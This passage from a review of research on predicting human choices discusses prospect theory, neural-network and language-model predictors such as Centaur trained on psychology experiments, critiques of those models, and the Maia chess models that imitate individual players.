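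They then predicted each person's choices without using any of that person's data, by averaging a model's predictions for everyone else who had faced the same problem. On mixed gambles, both versions of BEAST rose into the top three, and neither differed significantly from prospect theory. Part of prospect theory's lead therefore seems to come from how well it adjusts to a person whose choices are already recorded. An imitator would have such a record, so the individual comparison is more relevant to it, even though the competitions were better designed in other ways.

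### Networks trained on thousands of problems

Neural networks can learn patterns that nobody has written into a formula, but they need a lot of data. The 2015 competition supplied only 450 training points, each an average choice rate for one gamble and block of trials. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, made up for the shortage with artificial data from the cognitive model BEAST. They generated about 100,000 new gambles and trained a network to reproduce BEAST's forecast for each one. They then continued the training on the real choices, changing the network only slightly at each step so that it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST.

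In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) later tested a network trained this way. Its mean squared error on the 2015 test gambles was 0.0053, compared with 0.0098 for BEAST. The models predicted the share of participants choosing each option, so the improvement was in predicting an average across participants.

Bourgin and colleagues also released a much larger dataset, with more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems, collected online. Joshua Peterson and colleagues analysed it in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They wrote existing theories of choice as constrained neural networks, then removed the constraints step by step to see which assumptions reduced accuracy. According to Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths in *Machine Learning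 for Modeling Human Decisions*, prospect theory could match an unconstrained network once loss aversion and probability weighting could vary with context. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the resulting theory as a mixture of earlier ones that depends on details of the gamble, such as its largest and smallest payoffs. The 2021 study also predicted average choices.

A similar result holds for games, where the outcome also depends on another person's choice. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues recruited 4,900 people to play two-player games in which each player had two options (*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, 2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025). Every participant played 20 games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback. The study collected 93,460 decisions across 2,416 games, about 39 per game.

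The researchers scored theories by *completeness*, the share of a neural network's improvement over random guessing that a theory achieves. Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds perfectly to the other's strategy, reached 24%. A model that combined limited reasoning about the opponent, risk aversion, and a choice rule like the one for Ruth and Tom reached 82% with the same parameters in every game. When a network set the parameters separately for each game, completeness rose to 97%. Most of the gain came from letting players' consistency vary between games, because people find the better option more reliably in simple games than in complicated ones.

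A completeness of 97% means that a model is nearly as accurate as the neural network, which is itself imperfect. The target was again the share of people choosing each option. Zhu and colleagues wrote that they had focused on differences between games rather than between participants, so the 97% does not measure how well the model distinguishes one player from another.

Most decisions outside the laboratory don't come with exact odds. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) used 1,000 problems in which people chose between gambles described only in words, such as an option praised for its consistency but unable to offer high rewards. They further trained GPT-4o, a language model, on 900 of the problems and some numerical gambles. It then predicted the share of people choosing each option in the other 100 problems with a mean squared error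 of 0.011. About 31 people answered each problem, and sampling error in a share from 31 people can account for up to 0.008, so there was little room for improvement. Predictions based on scores for BEAST's psychological factors had a much larger error, 0.0395. For numerical gambles, however, a combination of BEAST and machine learning was more accurate than the language model. Each participant made just five choices, too few to learn much about any one person.

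Networks have also outperformed a simple model in an analysis of individual subjects. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compares several networks with the usual model for the Horizon Task, an experiment on when people try a less familiar option instead of the one that looks best. The usual model has few parameters and treats any pattern it can't express as random noise. The best network lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.543 to 0.426, which raises the typical probability given to the actual choice from about 58% to 65%. Some of what the usual model treated as noise was therefore predictable, although these patterns may be ones that most subjects share.

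### What carries over to other data

A model that imitates a person has to apply what it learned from one set of decisions to another. Thomas and colleagues tested this for gambles. They trained networks on either the laboratory data from the 2015 competition or the 13,000 online problems, and scored them on both. The table gives the mean squared errors on test gambles.

| Training data | 2015 laboratory data | 2018 laboratory data | Online data |
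|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 laboratory data | 0.0053 | 0.0064 | 0.0277 |
| 2015 laboratory data, with noise added to the predictions | 0.0143 | 0.0148 | 0.0153 |
| Online data | 0.0194 | 0.0238 | 0.0130 |

The laboratory network's error was about five times as high on the online data. More surprisingly, the network trained on far more problems also did badly on the laboratory data. Thomas and colleagues looked for the reason and found that online participants' choices were closer to 50/50, even when one gamble was plainly better. They suspected that some were guessing or paying little attention. When they modelled a proportion of participants as guessing and added noise to the rest, the laboratory network's error on the online data fell from 0.0277 to 0.0153.

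If they are right, the online network had learned to predict careless answers accurately, and more data of the same kind would not have fixed this. Anyone who wants a system to imitate a careful person has to consider how carefully the people in the training data chose, because a test on held-out data from the same source won't reveal the problem.

Andrews and colleagues studied how well models transfer between 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. The participants had stated their certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they considered as good as given gambles. The researchers compared prospect theory and expected utility theory with two black-box methods, which learn a rule from data without assuming any economic structure. When the training and test data came from the same group, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small, and prospect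 theory's error was on average 1.06 times that of a random forest.

The ranking changed when they trained the methods on one group and predicted another. They divided each method's error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group. For prospect theory, 90% of these ratios lay between 1.02 and 2.62, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did about equally well in their best cases, but the random forest was much less accurate when it failed.

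New gambles caused these failures more than new people did. In one of the 14 papers, participants in 30 countries had valued nearly the same 27 gambles, and with those data the black boxes transferred as well as the economic models. Andrews and colleagues show how a black box can fail on a new gamble, using an example in which the only training data is that somebody values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. A decision tree, a black-box method that sorts cases by their features, fits this by predicting 3. Expected utility theory fits it with a degree of caution that also gives 3. For a new gamble that pays 20 dollars with a 10% chance and 10 dollars otherwise, which people value at 11, the theory predicts just under 11. The tree still predicts 3, which is less than the worst possible outcome.

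*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, also concludes that economic models have the advantage when prediction requires extrapolation. More varied training data may shrink that advantage. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one, the black boxes came closer to the economic models. Models based on theory can also be inaccurate on a new kind of problem. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports that prospect theory fitted best in a task where people had to combine several chances of success, but that its predictions were still unsatisfactory and required calculations too hard for the participants to have done.

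These results all concern groups. Andrews and colleagues fitted one rule to each group of participants, so when two people valued the same gamble differently, the difference counted as error that no method could remove.

### Whether a person's parameters stay the same

Ruth's parameters are useful for prediction only if they still describe her next week. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, by Sifar and Srivastava, reports the kind of retest that CPC18 lacked. They gave 58 people choices between a safe and a risky option with the same expected value, and repeated 30 of the problems for each person one or two weeks later. The share of the group taking each risk was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between sessions. Individuals were much less consistent, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For someone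 who gambles half the time, that means making the same choice in about 66% of cases.

Models fitted to the group's choices matched individuals even less well, with kappas between 0.08 and 0.14. Individuals therefore probably have some stable tendencies in these choices that a forecast for the average person misses, though these are modest compared with the noise. The test was hard because the options had equal expected values, which makes many choices close to toss-ups, and because the participants were unpaid and so had little reason to think carefully.

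A second experiment suggests that some of the apparent noise comes from differences in what people know. In it, 47 people learned about the options by sampling outcomes before they chose. Their kappa was 0.33 overall, but between 0.73 and 0.78 in problems where the outcomes they saw favoured one option by nearly the same amount both times. Those problems may have been easier. Still, a model given the outcomes a person had just seen could apparently predict that person's choice much better than one given only the problem.

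Sifar and Srivastava also fitted prospect theory to the group's choices in one session and used it to predict those in the other. The predictions correlated with the group's choice rates at 0.71 in one direction and 0.78 in the other, compared with 0.82 when they fitted and tested the model on the same choices. Any model does better on the data it was fitted to, so this drop is only weak evidence that tastes had changed. The test also used group parameters, which can stay constant while individuals change in opposite directions.

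Differences between tasks look like the bigger problem. Peterson's study and the study of matrix games both found that the best parameters for the average person depend on the problem. The competition data suggest something similar for individuals, since whether a person departed from maximising in one way was mostly a poor guide to whether she would do so in another. Even if Ruth's α and γ describe how she handles small gambles with stated odds, they may be of little use for predicting how much risk she would accept in an operation or a job. A model could learn how her parameters change with the situation, but it would need examples of her choices in many situations.

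Brain recordings made while a person is deciding might pick up a passing mood or a shift of attention that her past choices can't reveal. To show that the recordings add anything, researchers would have to combine them with her past choices and the average choice of other people, and predict better than with those two alone. Predicting better than chance isn't enough, because brain activity also responds to features of the options, such as a large prize, that a model can read directly from the problem. Recordings are also hard to use for imitating a person, because she has to be in the scanner considering the decision, and by then it would be easier to ask her. They would be more useful beforehand, if they helped to estimate her lasting tastes from fewer choices.

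## Language models trained on many psychology experiments

A model such as prospect theory covers only choices between gambles. An imitator would also have to predict how somebody learns, remembers and plans, in tasks that nobody had modelled separately. The best-known attempt at a single model for all of this is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They trained Llama further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include gambles, memory tests, category learning and "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they have to discover.

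Binz and colleagues kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained small additions to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a fixed table of numbers $W$, the new output is

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are narrow tables of trainable numbers and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs has 64 million numbers in $W$. If the narrow tables have a width, or *rank*, of 8, they add only 128,000. Over the whole of Centaur the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters.

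### How a session becomes a score

Researchers transcribed each experiment by hand, turning each person's session into one text with the instructions, everything the person saw, and each response and its result. In one bandit session, the text first gives the instructions, which are to choose repeatedly between options L, G, O and U to win points. It then records that the participant pressed L for 84 points, G for 90, O for 53, U for 24, and G again for 92. Special marks surround every keypress, and only the text between them counted towards the score during training, so Centaur learned to predict people's responses and not the wording of the instructions.

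The model predicts the fifth keypress by giving a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far. If it gives G 60%, the negative log-likelihood for that choice is −ln 0.6, or 0.51; at 25%, it is 1.39. The real keypress and its 92 points are then added to the text, and the model predicts the sixth. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), lists the averages for each experiment. In this one, Centaur scored 0.70, the untuned Llama 0.88 and a standard learning model from psychology 0.90. Centaur therefore typically gave the chosen option a probability of about 50%, and the other two models gave it about 40%.

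### What the model knows about a "new" participant

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur had no data on a test participant at the start of a session, but its input for each later prediction included the choices that participant had already made. When it predicted a participant's fiftieth choice, for example, its input included the first 49.

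The cognitive models it was compared with used less information about each person. Each had one set of parameters, fitted jointly to all the training participants. The learning models updated their estimates with the payoffs a person received, but the prospect theory model made the same prediction for everyone facing a given gamble, regardless of their earlier choices.

This matters a lot for the CPC18 gambles in Psych-101, because participants faced each gamble 25 times in a row. Centaur scored 0.34 on them, the untuned Llama 0.41 and prospect theory 0.66, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. People mostly repeat their previous choice in such experiments. If they did so as often as in the 2015 competition, a rule that used only the previous choice would score about 0.46. Centaur beats that rule, so it has learned more than repetition, but its margin over prospect theory is a poor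 measure of how much more.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on each choice separately, without the rest of the session, in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between money now and money later. In this test, Centaur only matched the cognitive models and reached roughly half of the estimated limit on prediction. When given the rest of the session, it exceeded that limit, which is possible because the standard estimate ignores patterns across a person's choices. Centaur's whole advantage over the cognitive models in these two experiments therefore came from the person's own record.

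That record may reveal her lasting tastes, or only a habit of pressing the same key or a common reaction to a bad payoff. Researchers could test this by keeping her last few choices in the text and replacing the earlier ones with another participant's. If the predictions hardly changed, the model would be relying on recent habits that have little to do with who she is.

The cognitive models beat Centaur in two of the experiments in the 2024 table. In the Horizon Task, the cognitive model scored 0.36 and Centaur 0.40. In a grammar test, the comparison model scored 1.41 and Centaur 1.44. That comparison model was a lookup table of how often people gave each answer on each trial, which is an average-person baseline if everyone saw the items in the same order. The comparison models for the other experiments were not average-person baselines, so for most of Psych-101 we don't know whether Centaur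 predicts people better than the average of other people's answers would.

### Less and less familiar tasks

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods, starting with the setting most similar to the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
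| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new cover story was for the two-step task, in which a person's first choice affects which options they get for the second. Psych-101 has a version about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and the test version was about magic carpets. The underlying problem was the same, so this is not a novel task in the sense used here.

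The test of a new structure added a third option to the Horizon Task. Centaur was trained on Psych-101, which contains no three-option bandits but does include some with two options and some with four. The cognitive model did little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. Centaur's lead of more than half a point is less impressive than it looks, because the cognitive model had to use parameters fitted to the two-option version.

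Binz and colleagues deliberately kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data, so logical reasoning was the closest test to a novel task. Further training on other experiments raised the typical probability that the model assigned to a person's actual response from about 15% to 19%. Centaur also did well on six more types of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Smaller and untuned models were less consistent across these six.

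Outside tests have had mixed results. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur and Llama on nine published studies in which people read computer code and, for instance, worked out its output or rated its readability. Centaur scored 1.63 overall and Llama 1.85 (lower is better), and Centaur was significantly better in seven of the nine studies. Some of that advantage probably came from familiarity with the format of experiments. When the researchers removed the code, the task description and all earlier responses, Centaur's lead grew, apparently because it still predicted the single-character answers that most of these studies used.

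Centaur did worse than a specialised model on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) chose this test in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* because it was not in Centaur's training data.

In all these tests, the model predicted most of the scored choices after reading the same person's earlier responses in the task. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict a person's first choice in a situation new to both the person and the model.

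### Acting without the person

A model that predicts a person's choices well can still fail to imitate her, because an imitator has to work from its own earlier choices instead of hers. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. Suppose one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 trials. A model that always predicts the person will repeat her last choice will be right on nearly every trial, because its input is updated each time she switches. When the same model has to make the choices itself, it keeps repeating its own last choice, even after the payoffs change.

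Centaur had a milder form of this problem. Namazova and colleagues generated choices from a simple learning model, and Centaur predicted them better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the task alone, it adapted only weakly after the better and worse options swapped, and in some runs it stayed with the worse option to the end. Llama's own play looked more like the learning model's. In the Horizon Task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not do this when it played alone.

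Binz and colleagues had reported a better result for the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as people did. In the two-step task, the simulations also reproduced the mix of human strategies, with some players reasoning about where each first choice leads and others repeating choices that had been rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats that match as a sign that Centaur replicates the structure of human errors in the task. The two groups of researchers used different measures, so some of their results may be compatible, but they disagree about exploration.

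Even the favourable result concerns only the mix of strategies in the population. To test whether the model can imitate an individual, researchers would have to let it take over halfway through a person's session and compare its choices with the ones that person made from then on.

### Does Centaur use the task at all?

Several critics suspect that Centaur predicts people's behaviour without using information about the task they are doing. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the effects of task information and past choices. Centaur still beat specialised cognitive models in some tasks when it had no description of the task, and did worse than them in others when it had no history of choices. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of its advantage comes from the way people's choices depend on their previous ones.

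Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for four tasks in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but left the record of what the person saw and did.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false ones. It beat them on two when given only the choices. Liu and Ding took this as evidence that Centaur exploits statistical cues and does not really understand instructions, though they also found that it did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version.

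The instruction to answer J is a doubtful test of a model built to predict people's choices. The rest of the text still showed a person choosing among options as the real task required, so a good model should predict that she will keep ignoring the instruction. Answering J would show that the model can interpret the instruction, but it would be the wrong prediction for this person.

The cognitive models were also easy to beat. Liu and Ding used the four tasks that Centaur had captured best, which are among those where it had the largest lead over its rivals. On one of them, in which people accept or reject trees for a garden, the cognitive model scored 0.91 in the 2024 table. Lower scores are better, and a coin toss would score 0.69, so a model could lose a lot of information and still beat the cognitive model. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate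 human thinking?*, that the critique does not overturn the broader programme but shifts the burden of proof.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much wider test in August 2026. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and then removed information from the text in stages for eight of them, across 27 experiments. They measured what was left by *information retention*:

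$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, and $\ln k$ is the score for guessing at random among $k$ options. Suppose a model scores 0.44 on a two-way choice with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions. Random guessing scores 0.69, so the model's advantage over guessing falls from 0.25 to 0.21, and $R$ is $0.21/0.25 = 0.84$.

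That was also the average they found after removing the instructions, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But when they also replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape", retention fell to −0.12. With only the choices left, it was −0.26. Masking the stimuli and feedback accounted for 75.7% of the total loss, and removing the instructions for 12.5%. The models clearly depend on what the person saw and what happened to her. Instructions may matter less because a reader can often work out the rules of a task by watching someone do it.

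The negative figures mean the models scored below chance. A well-calibrated model that had only lost information would score at chance, so these models were making confident errors on text unlike anything in their training. The masking test shows what the trained models rely on, but not how well a model could predict people from their choices alone. To measure that, researchers would need to train a model on only the choices.

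Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The models' predictions barely changed in the first, where people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order carried no information. The predictions did change in the second, where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer. This is further evidence against a crude shortcut. It doesn't show whether the models learn anything specific about the person, since a model that predicted that everyone would respond to the stimuli in the same way would also fail when the stimuli were removed.

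### A predictor without a theory

*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a second kind of criticism. It accepts that Centaur predicts well, but objects that Binz and colleagues never put it through severe tests on the particular effects that psychologists use to tell theories apart. It also objects that nothing in the model reflects the basic limits of human thinking, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour. Finally, it argues that predicting behaviour does not explain it, and that cognitive scientists mainly want explanations.

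Oh and Gobet accept the last point. They say that models like theirs don't specify a mechanism and are not theories of cognition. They propose using them to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable. If such a model predicts responses that a theory fails to predict, the theory can be improved.

In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers gave the responses to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, which suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This strategy fitted the choices better than earlier theories did, but much worse than Centaur. In the responses that only Centaur predicted, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised theory that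 blended the two rules, instead of switching between them, fitted as well as Centaur. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of participants. AI agents developed theories from its simulated choices and tested them on ten experiments with real people, and theories built this way can generalise to humans.

A model can imitate a person without explaining their behaviour, so the complaint about explanation matters less here than it does in psychology. The complaint about implausible behaviour is more serious. Prospect theory transferred to new gambles more safely than black-box methods because its equations restricted what it could predict. Centaur has no comparable restriction, and the only way to find out whether it fails in a new situation is to test it in that situation.

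### Why size matters only for unfamiliar tasks

Centaur's 70 billion parameters are unnecessary for the experiments it was trained on. Gobet's reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524 on new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it once the trainable additions had a rank of 32 or more, and models with about a billion parameters also sufficed. At rank 16, the eight most comparable models scored between 0.509 and 0.537. Training on human data improved them by an average of 0.188, roughly ten times the gain from using a much larger model.

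Training on more data of the same kind also helped little. As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of training sessions for their largest model, the gain from each doubling fell from 0.016 to 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008.

Models of very different sizes end up with nearly the same error, so they have probably learned most of what they can from this training, and the remaining error may be noise. Oh and Gobet therefore treat the scores as an estimate of the ceiling on accuracy. That ceiling applies only to predictors that use nothing beyond the text of one session, and better information about the person could still raise it. The models might also all miss the same patterns, because all fourteen had the same basic architecture, data and training objective. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit could come from the training method instead of the behaviour.

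Oh and Gobet also tested the models on 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. The same eight scored between 0.788 and 1.033, a range almost nine times as wide as on familiar experiments. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untuned one, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that scored 0.869, whereas all fourteen had beaten it on familiar experiments.

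A likely reason is that all the models learn about the experiments in Psych-101 from the same training data, and a small model has enough capacity to learn what that data teaches. For a new kind of experiment, a model has to rely on what it learned from ordinary text about how tasks work and what people do, and larger models have learned more of that. The scores fit this explanation. Before training on the human data, a Qwen3 model was 0.062 better on Psych-101 and 0.118 better on the unfamiliar experiments than a Qwen3 model one-tenth its size. After training, its advantage was only 0.014 on Psych-101 but still 0.104 on the unfamiliar experiments.

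The largest models were still clearly the best on the unfamiliar experiments, so accuracy showed no sign of having reached a ceiling, and at least some of the smaller models' error was avoidable. The trained models in this comparison had at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown where the improvement would stop. The count of three out of fourteen also understates how useful the training was, because it compares some very small models with a much larger one, and because four of the fourteen could read at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of a session, which cut off a quarter or more of the trials.

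### Training a model as an assistant makes it a worse model of people

A *base model* only predicts text. Developers turn it into the kind of assistant most people use by training it further to follow instructions or reason correctly, which is called *post-training*. Binz, Akata and colleagues compared models before and after post-training in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

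In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than the version trained to follow instructions or to reason. The average gap in Cohen's d, the difference in scores divided by their standard deviation, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, but they have grown with successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the growing gap comes from the training developers add afterwards.

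Binz and colleagues found that models' single most likely answer matched people's responses less often after post-training. Overconfidence alone wouldn't change which answer a model ranks as most likely, so it can't be the whole explanation for the worse predictions. The gap was widest for language and reasoning tasks. People make systematic mistakes on reasoning tasks, and a model that has learned to give correct answers may no longer predict those mistakes.

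Post-training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur was post-trained on human choices, and it predicted people better than Llama by a d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 experiments that were new to Centaur. That gain is about twice the typical loss from training a model as an assistant. Post-training hurts prediction when it rewards the best answer instead of the answer a person would give, so an imitator built from a finished assistant starts with a slightly worse model of people.

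Psych-201 also records facts about many of its participants, and Binz and colleagues tested whether these help to predict individuals. Before each session, they placed a short interview giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores, where available. The interview had almost no effect on prediction (d between −0.02 and 0.02). The effect was small even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

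This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to imitate a person from a short profile, but the test made it hard for a profile to help. The models already had the participant's earlier choices in the session, which could reveal much of the same information as her age or diagnosis. They also hadn't been trained on how such facts relate to behaviour in experiments. A profile might help more with her first few choices, when the models have little or no record of her behaviour to use, and an average over whole sessions would hide that.

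Psych-101 and Psych-201 cover a great many people but, as Oh and Gobet point out, nobody in them appears in more than one experiment. Researchers therefore can't use either dataset to check whether a person's behaviour in one task helps to predict what she does in another, or whether a longer record of her behaviour would improve predictions.

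## Predicting the moves of individual chess players

Chess should be among the easiest settings in which to predict what a specific person would do, because players leave much longer records than participants in psychology experiments. Some have played tens of thousands of recorded games, each containing dozens of decisions. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020; published in 2022) reports that Lichess, an online chess site that publishes its games move by move, hosts almost 100 million games a month. Chess programs, known as engines, have been better than any human since about 2005, so researchers can also use them to check how good each move was.

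### Predicting players of a given strength

Lichess gives every player a rating based on their results. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) describes nine neural networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1999. The developers trained each network on 12 million games from its band to predict the human's move rather than find the best one.

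The usual score is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. A typical position allows 20 or more moves, so random guesses would mostly be wrong. The developers left out the first ten plies of each game (a ply is one move by one player) because many people have memorized their openings. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

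Stockfish, a leading engine, matched about 35–40% of human moves, even in versions that could look only a few moves ahead. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46%. The Maia networks matched between 46% and 52%, and each did best on players near its own rating band. Weaker players therefore make characteristic mistakes that a network can learn, rather than just playing strong chess with random errors added.

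Chess engines play well because they search through possible continuations before choosing a move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that this kind of search made predictions of human moves less accurate, so the paper's model, Maia, chooses a move without searching.

Later models are more accurate. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Averaged over three skill groups, it matched 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks tested. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of moves in a different set of games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2.

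Some of that progress may come from information about the player. Maia-2 uses only the current position, but Maia-3 also uses the seven positions before it. In a small version of Maia-3, adding those earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly by improving predictions of weaker players' moves. Monroe and colleagues suggest that recent moves reveal something about who is playing. If so, Maia-3's predictions draw on a little information about each person, much as Centaur's draw on a participant's earlier choices.

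### Learning from one player's games

A Maia network makes the same prediction for everyone in a rating band, so it serves as an average-person baseline for players of that strength. To model individuals, McIlroy-Young and colleagues took the network for the 1900 band and continued training it on one player's games. They did this for 400 players with at least 20,000 games each, and tested each model on games by the same player that were left out of training. The personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the nearest Maia, although the researchers had expected no improvement. The table includes some players with fewer games.

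| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

The rows cover different people, but Maia did about equally well on all of them, so the growing advantage probably comes from the extra games. With only 1,000 games, the personal models did worse than Maia, perhaps because they learned chance patterns in those games as if they were the player's habits.

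The personal models did worse than Maia on other people's games, so their advantage came from learning about a particular player and not just from more training on chess. They did about as well on their own players' games from the month after the training games ended, so the players' habits lasted at least that long, although the researchers had chosen people with steady ratings.

In CPC18, by contrast, no entrant beat the average-person baseline. One likely reason is that the entrants had only 625 choices by each person, whereas 5,000 chess games contain about 200,000 decisions. The gain in chess is still modest, and even a personal model trained on 40,000 games fails to predict 42% of the player's moves.

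Few people have played enough for this method. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Their system, Maia4All, needs only 20 games from a new player because it first learns from other people how players differ:

1. The researchers choose frequent players at every skill level and give each one a *vector*, a list of numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. They train Maia-2 and these vectors together on the players' games.
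2. A second network reads 20 games by a new player and finds the frequent players whose moves are most similar.
3. The system averages those players' vectors, giving more weight to the closest matches, and uses the result as the new player's starting vector.
4. It then adjusts this vector, and nothing else, to predict the new player's recorded moves as well as possible.

Maia-2 matched 51.5% of moves by players it had not seen before. Maia4All matched 53.2% after 20 games, 53.7% after 500 and 53.8% after 2,500. About three-quarters of the gain came from the first 20 games, which suggests that a few games are enough to identify a player's general type and that later games add little. Adjusting the whole network as well as the vector raised accuracy after 500 games from 53.7% to 54.0%.

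Some of Maia4All's gain could come from its extra training on frequent players rather than from the new player's own games. Tang and colleagues tried the retrained network with only Maia-2's standard vector for the player's rating, and it matched just 50.1% of moves. This isn't a fair control, though, because the standard vectors were made to work with the network before it was retrained. A better test would be to give each new player a vector fitted to another player with the same rating.

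### Why recognising a player is easier than predicting a move

Personal models can also identify who played a set of games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on the same games and picked the player whose model correctly predicted the most moves. The table shows how often they were right. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

| Games available | All moves | After ply 10 | After ply 30 |
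|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Models can identify a player 98% of the time even though they miss more than 40% of that player's moves, because a small advantage in accuracy adds up over many moves. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and a wrong one predicts 50%. The two are hard to tell apart on any one move, but over 4,000 moves, or about 100 games, the right model should make 2,200 correct predictions and the wrong one 2,000. If their errors are independent, chance would typically change that 200-move difference by only about 45, so the right model will almost certainly be ahead.

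McIlroy-Young and colleagues derive a general bound. Suppose that each of $n$ models predicts a share $p$ of other people's moves, where $p$ is at least one half, and a share $p(1+\varepsilon)$ of its own player's moves. The right model will come first with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if the number of moves $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

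In the example, where ε is 0.1 and there are 400 candidates, about 19,900 moves are enough for a 90% chance of success. This bound is cautious, and far fewer moves were enough in practice. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 1,700 moves, but halving the models' advantage quadruples the number required.

Opening habits also make players easier to recognize. Accuracy fell sharply without the first 30 plies, although this left fewer moves to judge from. Maia4All's matching network can identify one of 1,100 frequent players from about 20 games with 89% accuracy, but it only has to choose from a fixed list of people rather than predict what one of them will do in a new position.

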